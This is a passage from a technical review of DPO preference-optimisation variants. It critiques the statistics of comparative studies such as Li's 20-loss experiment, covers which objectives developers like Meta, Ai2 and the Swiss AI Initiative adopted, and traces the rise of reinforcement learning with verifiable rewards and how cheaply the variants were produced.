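To test this, the team trained tiny neural networks to rank pairs of invented responses. In half of the data sets, both responses to certain prompts received the same bonus. Without the bonus, the networks ranked equally well whichever loss they were trained with. With it, networks trained with pointwise losses ranked worse than the others when they had three hidden units, but equally well when they had more than four. In the 8B models, pairwise training also left larger differences between the average scores of different prompts, as the explanation predicts.

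The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it is weak evidence about language models. The main problem is that nobody measured in advance how hard the data were for each model. The same chat data are classed as very hard for the 3B model and middling for the 8B model based on the results. An independent measure, fixed before training, would make the explanation much easier to refute.

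### Twenty losses without tuning

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested far more losses but did not tune them individually. The main experiment on variants trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. The score was the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model solved.

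| Method | Mean score (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

Testing 19 alternatives at the usual 5% threshold would give about a 62% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent and no variant really differed from DPO. Li therefore divided the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), which lowered it to a p-value of 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and only SimPO did significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

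That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The paper's appendix puts the chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations at 80%, but with five runs per method it is about 20% at the ordinary significance threshold and about 2% at the corrected one. Since DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the test could reliably detect only differences of roughly seven points or more. It would usually have missed an improvement of four points, which is about the size of ORPO's and DPOP's measured leads.

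ORPO's lead may also come from its supervised fine-tuning term, which trains the model to imitate correct solutions. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 54.4% on this model, ahead of every preference method in the main comparison.

### The seeding fault

A software bug makes the statistics harder to interpret. Training programs normally shuffle their data according to a number called a seed, so that repeated runs differ. Li discovered that the shuffling component had always used seed 0, so in most cases supposedly separate runs had produced identical models.

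Li corrected the fault and retrained the five main methods that do not sample responses during training, with three seeds each at 1.5 billion parameters. The appendix reports that, in the 100 runs, 12 of the 20 losses ended training with exactly the same loss value under all five seeds, apparently because of this fault. If the seeds produced identical models, those models should also give identical answers, because the evaluation involved no random sampling. But accuracy varied across seeds for every method, and the paper does not explain why.

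The size of that variation determines which differences count as significant. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in the 100-run experiment but only 0.61 in the corrected runs. With the smaller figure, ORPO's lead would easily pass even the corrected threshold. Every IPO run in the corrected set beat every DPO run, with scores of 52.0% to 52.5% against 48.2% to 49.6%. Three runs per method are few, but they suggest that IPO has a real advantage at these settings.

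The corrected runs also affect Li's estimate that the choice of loss function accounts for about one percentage point, compared with roughly 50 for model size. The spread between DPO, IPO and KTO was 1.2 points before the correction, close to that estimate, but 3.2 points afterwards.

### Why SimPO came last, then first

SimPO's poor result is weak evidence of how it performs with its intended settings. The paper states that each variant used its published default settings, but its appendix lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. PyTorch's documentation gives 2.0 to 2.5 as the typical range for β. The best β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found was 20, on similar data and also with Qwen2.5 models.

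The low β has a large effect because SimPO's target lead is γ/β, the amount by which the chosen response's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected one's. At Li's settings the lead is 5, so the chosen response's tokens would typically have to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the lead is 0.5 and the ratio is about 1.65.

The low β also means that training keeps pushing apart pairs the model already ranks correctly, with almost no drop in strength. When the lead grows from 0 to 1, the weight on a pair falls from 0.73 to 0.27 at β = 2 and γ = 1, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 at Li's settings.

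With the same settings, SimPO came first on seven-billion-parameter models, and Li presents this reversal as a major finding. The result depends on how the evaluation extracts answers. Strict matching accepts a number only in the required format, while flexible extraction also accepts other formats.

| Training, 7B model | Strict matching (%) | Flexible extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
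| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |

With flexible extraction, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to unusually good formatting. The model may instead have given a correctly formatted answer and then kept writing. Flexible extraction commonly takes the last number in the text, so any later number would replace the correct answer.

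The change in ranking also coincided with a change in training method. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, but trained all the parameters of the smaller models in the main comparison. To separate the effect of training method from that of model size, Li also used LoRA at 3B and found little difference. But that test is a poor measure of how a training technique affects mathematical ability, because formatting dominates the results at that size. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible extraction.

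The methods barely differed outside GSM8K. On MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other, which is less than the standard error of a single score. On three general reasoning tests, the spread was 0.47 points. The models had trained only on GSM8K problems, so these results show that the training had little effect elsewhere, whichever loss it used.

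### Which losses did the study run?

Several descriptions in Li's list of variants do not match the methods they name. The documentation for oxRL, the software Li built for the study, describes some of the same losses differently.

| Name | In the paper | In the software's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Online DPO | DPO with a learned offset |
| RDPO | A robust divergence penalty | A penalty on length |
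| RobustDPO | Distributionally robust DPO | A loss resistant to outliers |
| AlphaPO | Alpha-divergence | SimPO with a reshaped reward |
| DPOP | Preference-weighted optimisation | DPO with protection for the chosen response |
| EXO | Exponentiated gradient | Efficient exact optimisation |

The documentation describes ODPO, RDPO, AlphaPO and DPOP more accurately than the paper's list does, so some of the errors may be confined to the list. But the documentation still differs from the original methods in places. Amini and colleagues calculate ODPO's offset from quality scores, whereas the software learns it, according to the documentation. The rDPO of Chowdhury and colleagues corrects for a known rate of wrong labels, and neither description of RobustDPO matches this. A result for "ODPO" or "RobustDPO" in this study should not count for or against the published method unless someone has compared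 the code with the original formula.

Cal-DPO's high final loss may be harmless. Li lists Cal-DPO among the losses with pathological training because its final loss was between 10 and 45. Under the original formula with β = 0.1, however, the loss starts at about 50.7, since both log-ratios are 0 and their targets are 5 and −5, so a final loss in that range would be ordinary progress.

### A search across 3,500 runs

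*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google, reports more than 3,500 training runs on Gemma models with two billion parameters. It covers 18 methods, including classical reinforcement learning, but not ORPO or SimPO. For each method and task, the team tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one method-specific setting.

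A larger Gemma model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model that training started from. The table shows win rates for the direct preference methods.

| Method | Summaries (%) | Helpful and harmless dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| DRO | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| EXO | 51 | 48 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

No direct method beat DPO on either task. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently strong methods, but its dialogue answers were no better than the starting model's. A smaller judge model gave IPO 48% on dialogue and DPO 67%.

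These differences are large enough to matter, although each score comes from only 200 prompts and has a margin of error of six or seven points. The judge was right about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, they would shrink a true difference between two methods to 40% of its size, so the real gaps could be larger than those in the table.

The comparison is less informative about the original losses. It used an online version of DPO, unlike most papers on variants. DPO did best on summaries with β set to 0, but the ordinary DPO loss is constant at that value and cannot train a model, so β must have had a different role in this software. GPO scored 20 points lower than DPO on dialogue, even though GPO is a family of losses that includes DPO. Some of the differences in the table therefore probably come from implementation and tuning.

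*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also compared several variants. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, it kept β fixed, used models of a single size and left out ORPO. Li adds that it did not repeat training with different seeds. Because β was fixed, the comparison cannot show whether a loss is better or just happens to suit the chosen β.

### Earlier waves of variants

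Li draws a parallel with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Researchers proposed many new losses for GANs, but Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) found in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and repeated runs, and that none consistently beat the original loss.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim reached a similar conclusion about metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items, such as photographs of the same bird species, close together, in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Papers had reported large gains over older loss functions, but most of the improvement disappeared when all the methods used the same network and were tuned on separate validation data.

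Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested changes to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Most brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions were mostly either small changes or ones developed in the same code base that the team used for its tests. A method's advantage in one laboratory's software can therefore disappear in another's.

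The parallel fits the T-Tech comparison better than Li's, because the GAN and metric learning studies tuned the competing methods before concluding that they were alike, and Li did not. The DPO variants are also not all alike, since the pointwise losses did clearly worse on two chat models.

Equal quality can also be a success for a variant with another purpose, such as using unpaired ratings or doing without a reference model.

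### What a sound comparison would need

In a better test, researchers would first check the code for each variant by reproducing a published result with the original settings. This would have revealed that SimPO's β was unsuitable and settled which methods the names in Li's list refer to.

A fair comparison would give each method the same number of tuning attempts and extend the search whenever the best setting lay at the edge of the range. The final scores would come from prompts or problems not used to choose the settings.

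The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference worth detecting. If scores vary between runs as much as DPO's did in the 100-run experiment, researchers would need about 40 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point advantage after correcting for 19 comparisons. That is eight times as many runs as Li used. Testing only the two or three most promising variants would require a weaker correction and far fewer runs in total.

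The data should also suit the claims. A comparison on clean preference pairs cannot show whether rDPO handles wrong labels better than DPO, or whether KTO makes good use of unpaired ratings. Testing rDPO's claim requires labels with realistic errors, and testing KTO's requires unpaired ratings from real users.

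## Which of these objectives did model developers adopt?

Developers who have published their training methods mostly kept DPO and made small changes to it. The table lists the preference objectives of eight models with public reports. None of the eight uses IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO as its main objective, but several use ideas from them.

| Model | Developer | Date of report | Preference objective |
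|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Hugging Face | October 2023 | DPO |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | DPO with a fine-tuning term, then RPO |
| Llama 3 | Meta | July 2024 | DPO with a fine-tuning term |
| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | November 2024 | Length-normalised DPO |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | July 2025 | APO |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | September 2025 | Length-normalised QRPO |
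| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | December 2025 | Length-normalised DPO |
| LLM-jp-4 | LLM-jp, a Japanese consortium | October 2026 | DPO |

Eight models are too few to show that developers never used a particular variant. In April 2024, for example, Hugging Face, Argilla and KAIST released a Zephyr model with 141 billion parameters that they had trained with ORPO.

### DPO with a fine-tuning term

Zephyr used the DPO loss as published. In mid-2024 NVIDIA and Meta both combined the DPO loss with a fine-tuning term on the chosen response, similar to the terms used earlier in SLiC-HF, RRHF and ORPO.

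NVIDIA added a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to imitate chosen responses, in order to counter likelihood displacement. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily as the gap between them grew, even when the chosen response was good. Imitating poor responses would do harm, so NVIDIA used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses.

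NVIDIA then trained the model further with its own loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). DPO keeps widening the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses, however close they are in quality. NVIDIA blamed this for overfitting and for the "unlearning" of good rejected responses. RPO instead trains the gap to match the difference between a reward model's scores, so two responses of nearly equal quality end up with similar implicit rewards. Like IPO, RPO sets a finite target for the gap, but its target differs for each pair. NVIDIA used 300,000 pairs and kept a fine-tuning term with a weight of 0.00001.

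Meta gave its fine-tuning term a weight of 0.2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the term kept the chosen responses from losing probability and preserved the desired format. Meta also excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the DPO loss. Because both responses in a pair contain these tokens, the loss pushes their probability up in one response and down in the other. Meta found that this could cause the model to repeat the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

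Meta had also tried PPO, but DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Meta ran six rounds of training rather than one pass over a fixed dataset, and collected new comparisons for each round, mostly between answers from its latest models. Annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, and Meta discarded pairs from the two weakest levels. Although DPO's loss doesn't need a reward model, Meta trained one to select the best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt for supervised fine-tuning.

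### Length normalisation

SimPO's most lasting contribution to released models may be length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Meng and colleagues tested it after other researchers asked whether SimPO's length normalisation and margin could also improve DPO. Ai2 compared several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early fine-tuned model, and chose length-normalised DPO for Tülu 3. The table shows each method's best average benchmark score in *Tulu 3* (2024).

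| Method | Passes through the data | Settings tried | Best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 1 | 2 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 1 | 2 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 3 | 5 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 1 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, but Ai2 tried it six times and plain DPO only once. The number of passes mattered more than the normalisation. With everything else equal, going from three passes to one raised the score of length-normalised DPO from 53.4 to 57.3. With three passes and the same learning rate and batch size, length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7 depending on β, against 55.2 for plain DPO. Ai2 did not report a one-pass run of plain DPO.

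Ai2 said it used DPO because it is simpler and faster than PPO, and normalised by length because this should reduce the bias towards long answers in human and model preferences. Its final β was 5, which is 50 times the usual 0.1 but is divided by the length of the response. For a 300-token answer, this gives about 0.017 per token, within the range that worked best for ordinary DPO in tests by Liu, Liu and Cohan.

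The Apertus team provided better evidence by comparing DPO with and without normalisation, and found that normalisation consistently helped. Meng and colleagues had found a clear benefit only when the chosen and rejected responses differed systematically in length.

SimPO did slightly worse than DPO in a later test on Tülu 3's fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO raised the model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO raised it to 62.4. Most of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4. SimPO had beaten DPO on that benchmark in its original paper.

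### APO and QRPO

Two of the eight models use a pointwise loss. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), the family that includes APO-Zero. Other developers sometimes call it DPO, as Ai2 does in *Olmo 3* (2025).

The Swiss AI Initiative trained its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models with Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO). *Apertus* (2025) gives two objections to DPO: a preference pair carries less information than a score for each response, and DPO can lower the probability of both responses. The team also wanted to avoid online reinforcement learning because it is expensive and needs careful tuning.

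DPO needs pairs to cancel the normalising constant Z. QRPO instead makes Z computable by replacing the reward with a percentile rank: the share of the reference model's own answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If the model's answers have distinct scores, their ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z has a known value:

Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

The loss is then the squared difference between the two sides of DPO's reward formula:

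loss = (rank − β · log Z − β · log-ratio)²

The Apertus team set β to 5 and divided it by response length, which gave an average β of about 0.03. At that value, β · log Z is about 0.89, so training raises an answer's probability only if it ranks above about 89% of the model's own answers. The target probability is about 33 times the original for a top-ranked answer and far below the original for a middling one. The ranks are coarse because the team estimated them from only ten answers per prompt.

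QRPO and DPO performed similarly on the 8B model, and QRPO did better on the 70B model. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced QRPO, the 8B Llama model passed an average of 32.7% of test cases on programming problems after QRPO, 30.2% after DPO and 22.3% after SimPO. On the validation problems, however, QRPO and DPO both scored about 32%.

QRPO's ability to use scores directly also suited a second stage of Apertus's training, on politically or morally controversial questions. A judge model scored answers from 1 to 9 for agreement with the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 principles that the team had written and tested in a survey of Swiss residents.

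### Changing the data instead of the loss

Developers often gained more from new preference data than from a new loss. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train the same fine-tuned Llama model on each of five public data sets, keeping the training settings constant. The model averaged 50.1% before DPO and between 50.2% and 54.0% after it, with the highest score coming from the Tülu 3 data set. The data sets differed in size as well as quality, but a smaller mixture selected from all five scored higher than any of them.

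Ai2's experiments for Tülu 3 support the same conclusion. Increasing the number of distinct prompts improved the results, while adding pairs for the same prompts did not. Switching among five judge models to label the pairs changed the average score by at most 0.7 points.

For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ai2 built 200,000 pairs by a simple rule. The chosen response came from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model in the same family. No judge compared them. Ai2 tested the value of this contrast on a development version with seven billion parameters:

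| Training | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 70.3 |
| More fine-tuning, on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen responses made it worse, probably because it had already learned from better ones, but training it to prefer them to much weaker responses improved it. The fine-tuning term used in Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 would probably have hurt here, since it trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.

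### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

After DPO, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program determines the reward, for example by checking a math answer against a known solution or running code on test cases. Developers now use this kind of training for much of their work on improving reasoning. Li credits DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with showing that reinforcement learning alone could produce sophisticated reasoning.

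The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, which replaces PPO's critic. If two of eight answers are correct, and rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get +0.75 and the others −0.25. The original version also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. If all the answers are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

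Like a pairwise loss, GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty largely cancels out. Unlike DPO, it always compares answers newly generated by the model being trained.

Unlike a reward model, a program that checks a sum does not become less accurate as the policy drifts, so checkable rewards remove one of the main reasons for caution in RLHF. Ai2 removed the KL penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning and reported that this caused no over-optimisation. Narrow rewards can still distort a model. When Ai2 trained only on IFEval-type instructions, IFEval scores rose but AlpacaEval scores fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat answers scored by a judge model, prevented this.

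Reinforcement learning also keeps producing new training data. Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning run for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps. The model's score rose from 72.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students, and from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench, which tests models on instructions unlike those in IFEval. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of computing resources. With DPO, by contrast, Ai2 found it important to stop training early.

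This training takes a lot of computation, most of it to generate answers. The 32B model used 20 machines to write answers and eight to train on them, and the training machines were idle 75% of the time. The first run for the 7B reasoning model took about 15 days. For comparison, DPO on Tülu 3's 8B model took ten hours on one machine with eight GPUs, though its answers were much shorter.

When discussing the model's comparatively weak results in mathematics and programming, the Apertus team notes in its report that it had not yet used checkable rewards.

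### Is online training better than offline training?

Moving from DPO to GRPO changes where the responses come from, what the reward measures and which loss the model minimises. Few experiments separate the effects of these changes.

Li's study of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct shows the clearest numerical advantage for online training. A version of GRPO called SGRPO solved 58.0% of GSM8K test problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO, averaged over three runs each. Both methods trained on the same problems, and DPO's preference pairs came from the model's own earlier answers. Li concludes that training online rather than offline adds about nine points.

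That figure depends heavily on the methods compared. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions scored 54.4%, so the lead over the best offline method is 3.6 points. Two other versions of GRPO did worse than DPO, at 39.6% and 5.2%, although Li evaluated them after only the first of three passes. On a smaller 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 34.0% and SGRPO 32.5%. On MATH, the harder set of problems, SGRPO came fourth of the five methods tested.

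Online training was less successful when the reward came from a learned model. Meta preferred DPO to PPO for Llama 3, and the two scored within 0.3 points of each other in Ai2's comparison for Tülu 3. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that DPO outperformed PPO because PPO exploited errors in its reward model. The paper's own reinforcement learning method, BSPO, was designed to prevent this and outperformed DPO. The paper attributes DPO's lower score to its inability to explore new responses and its dependence on dataset quality.

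Developers can get some of the benefit of fresh responses without reinforcement learning. Ai2 found that DPO worked better when some of Tülu 3's preference pairs included answers from the model about to be trained, and Meta's six rounds of new comparisons served a similar purpose. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation in which the responses in the data determine which solutions DPO can reach, and more frequent good responses strengthen its gradient. However, the *Humanline* experiments suggest that fresh data is not always necessary, since training on stored responses with altered losses matched online training.

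Ai2 also tested DPO and reinforcement learning separately and together on the 7B version of Olmo 3's reasoning model. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks | IFEval (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
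| Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 | 73.4 |

DPO alone did slightly better on average than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and the combination did best. Each row comes from a single evaluation, so differences of a point or less on one benchmark mean little. DPO also used answers from Qwen3 32B, whereas reinforcement learning relied on the model's own. The result supports using both stages but does not show that offline training is better.

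The two stages also improved different abilities. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2% to 69.7%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8%. On AIME 2025, DPO raised the score from 8.2% to 23.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 57.9%.

### Offline objectives in 2026

Plain DPO was still in use in October 2026. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model that activates about 3 billion parameters per token. The team summed log-probabilities over the whole response, as in the original method, but set β to 0.5, which is five times the original default and at least ten times the values that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues. LLM-jp's models therefore probably stayed much closer to their starting points.

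Researchers also still used Ai2's version. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained small models with length-normalised DPO, citing the Tülu 3 results as the reason. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used both versions, with β = 5 for the length-normalised one. It computed the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, which removes much of the practical advantage of ORPO and SimPO.

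"DPO" in a technical report can therefore mean at least two losses, and a β from one is unsuitable for the other. On the worked pair, LLM-jp's β of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.201 with plain DPO but 0.662 with the length-normalised version, barely below the starting value of 0.693.

These examples show that some developers kept using offline preference training after adopting reinforcement learning, but not how common the practice remains. The leading closed laboratories publish little about their training objectives, and Djuhera and colleagues note that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs either. These companies may be using variants that do not appear in public reports.

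## Who produced the variants, how fast and with what resources?

Small teams produced most of the DPO variants, and in early 2024 they published at least two new ones a month. They usually trained models of seven to nine billion parameters that companies had released publicly, and a single run could cost as little as $12 in computing time. From June 2024, some researchers also used programs to search for new losses and found some that worked about as well as DPO, or slightly better.

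### Eighteen months of preprints

The table lists DPO and eleven variants by the date each paper's first version appeared on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review.

| Method | First version | Institutions | Authors | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29 May 2023 | Stanford | 6 | 6B |
| IPO | 18 October 2023 | Google DeepMind | 7 | No language model |
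| CPO | 16 January 2024 | Johns Hopkins, Microsoft | 8 | 13B |
| KTO | 2 February 2024 | Stanford, Contextual AI | 5 | 30B |
| DPOP | 20 February 2024 | Abacus.AI | 6 | 72B |
| rDPO | 1 March 2024 | Microsoft Research | 3 | 7B |
| ORPO | 12 March 2024 | KAIST | 3 | 7B |
| R-DPO | 28 March 2024 | Stanford | 4 | 2.8B |
| SimPO | 23 May 2024 | Virginia, Princeton | 3 | 9B |
| DiscoPOP | 12 June 2024 | Sakana AI, Oxford, Cambridge | 7 | 7B |
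| APO | 12 August 2024 | Ghent, Contextual AI, Stanford | 8 | 8B |
| Mirror Preference Optimization | November 2024 | Oxford | 5 | Mainly simulated robots |

IPO appeared 142 days after DPO, KTO 107 days after IPO, ORPO 39 days after KTO, and SimPO 72 days after ORPO. All four came out within a year of DPO.

No team in the table had more than eight authors, and three of the teams had only three, while the InstructGPT paper had 20. Author counts are a rough measure of effort, but these are consistent with the difference in the work. The InstructGPT team had to collect demonstrations and comparisons, train a reward model and run reinforcement learning, whereas the inventor of a DPO variant could reuse other people's data and change one function.

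Some variants came from people who had worked on DPO, including three of R-DPO's four authors and Eric Mitchell, who proposed cDPO. Other teams, including those behind ORPO and SimPO, had no such connection. Start-ups also took part. KTO's first author, Kawin Ethayarajh of Stanford, worked on the method as an intern at Contextual AI.

Preprints explain part of the speed, because researchers could build on a method long before a conference published it. Meng and colleagues included ORPO in their comparison ten weeks after its preprint appeared and almost six months before EMNLP, the conference that published it.

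### How many variants were there?

The number of variants depends on what counts as one. The broadest available count comes from the 2025 DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, which sorts 168 of its references by data, learning framework, constraint and model property. These include DPO itself, the earlier RRHF, and papers that changed the data or the sampling of responses but kept the loss, so the number of new objectives is far lower than 168.

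A stricter rule counts a method only if it has its own name and its own loss, trains directly on preferences or ratings without reinforcement learning, and first appeared between June 2023 and November 2024. At least 21 methods meet these conditions:

- **2023:** f-DPO, IPO, cDPO, ULMA and Maximum Preference Optimization
- **January to May 2024:** CPO, KTO, NCA, ODPO, DPOP, rDPO, ORPO, R-DPO, BCO, ROPO and SimPO
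- **June to November 2024:** DiscoPOP, Dr. DPO, LN-DPO, APO and ASFT

Eleven of the 21 date from the first five months of 2024. ULMA (Unified Language Model Alignment), which is little known today, came out two months before KTO. Hong and colleagues cite both as methods that need no preference pairs.

The true number is higher than 21. Liu and colleagues describe five methods that are not in the list above, all for the single problem of preferences that differ between groups of people: EM-DPO, MinMax-DPO, MallowsPO, GRPO and GDPO. Li compared DPO with 19 alternatives, but chose them for an experiment and did not attempt a complete list. The software built for that study implements 51 training algorithms, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

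New variants continued to appear, with RePO, QRPO and *Humanline* in 2025 and IRPO and N-SimPO in 2026. Some later papers adapted preference training to particular uses, such as mathematical reasoning (*MDPO*, 2025) and recommending products or content (*On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, 2025). Both papers present SimPO's loss as background, as the first variants had done with DPO's.

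Even the surveys have nearly the same title. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications* because they thought existing reviews did not capture how fast the field was moving. Liu and colleagues cite that survey and called their own *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

### One name for several methods

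With so many methods called "something preference optimization", researchers began to run out of abbreviations.

| Abbreviation | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Identity Preference Optimization (2023) | Implicit Preference Optimization (2025) |
| MPO | Maximum Preference Optimization (2023) | Mirror Preference Optimization (2024) |
| GRPO | A method that protects the worst-served group of people | Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm |
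| ODPO | DPO with an offset | Online DPO |
| DPO | Direct Preference Optimization (2023) | Discovered Policy Optimisation (2022) |

The second IPO appeared in February 2025 in a paper subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier*, which echoes the subtitle of the DPO paper. It uses a language model's own judgments to build preference pairs, so it has little in common with the first IPO, a squared loss from Google DeepMind. Liu and colleagues use both meanings of GRPO in their survey and distinguish them only by reference number.

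These clashes can cause errors, such as the wrong description of ODPO in Li's list of variants. A reader has to check the formula in each paper before combining results for "ODPO".

### What an inventor needed

The mathematics behind the variants was often short. DPO's derivation takes three steps, and many variants repeat it with one change, such as a different penalty or an added margin. IPO required more original theory, including a proof that its loss has a unique minimum, but that proof is only about a page long.

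The code could be shorter still. A standard implementation of DPO receives four numbers for each preference pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model. From these it computes the gap between the log-ratios, which programmers usually call `logits`. Three of the losses then differ in a single line of Python:

| Loss | Line of code |
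|---|---|
| DPO | `losses = -F.logsigmoid(self.beta * logits)` |
| Hinge loss, as in SLiC | `losses = torch.relu(1 - self.beta * logits)` |
| IPO | `losses = (logits - 1 / (2 * self.beta)) ** 2` |

Public libraries supplied the rest of the program. Hugging Face's TRL loads models and data, runs the training loop and handles the reference model, and its DPO trainer has a setting that selects the loss. Hong and colleagues used TRL to train the DPO and PPO models they compared with ORPO. Hugging Face also published the *Alignment Handbook*, a repository with complete recipes for training models such as Zephyr. A researcher could run one of these recipes with DPO and then with a new loss, and compare the results.

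The models were free as well. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and the French start-up Mistral released its seven-billion-parameter model that September, before most of the variants appeared. The inventors therefore did not have to pay for pretraining, which was by far the most expensive step. Meta reported using 184,320 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor) to pretrain the smallest Llama 2 model, which has seven billion parameters. Preference training on a model of that size can take as few as four GPU-hours.

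Preference data had been another large expense. UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, removed that expense for many teams by providing around 61,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4. ORPO, SimPO and several later methods used this dataset. Anthropic's HH-RLHF and OpenAI's Reddit summary datasets were also public.

Finally, a team needed a judge model to evaluate its results. Grading one model on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo cost about $10, which was cheap for a final comparison but added up when a team tested dozens of settings.

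These shared tools made the work faster but more uniform. Many of the papers tested a loss on the same few base models, with the same data and the same family of judge models. A method that happened to suit UltraFeedback, or to produce the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly, could therefore look better than it was.

### What the experiments cost

Of the well-known papers, the one on IPO needed the least computing power. Azar and colleagues trained no language model, so they could run all their experiments on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 32 GB of memory, comparable to a good laptop. They did not release their code, which makes the inconsistent examples in the paper harder to resolve.

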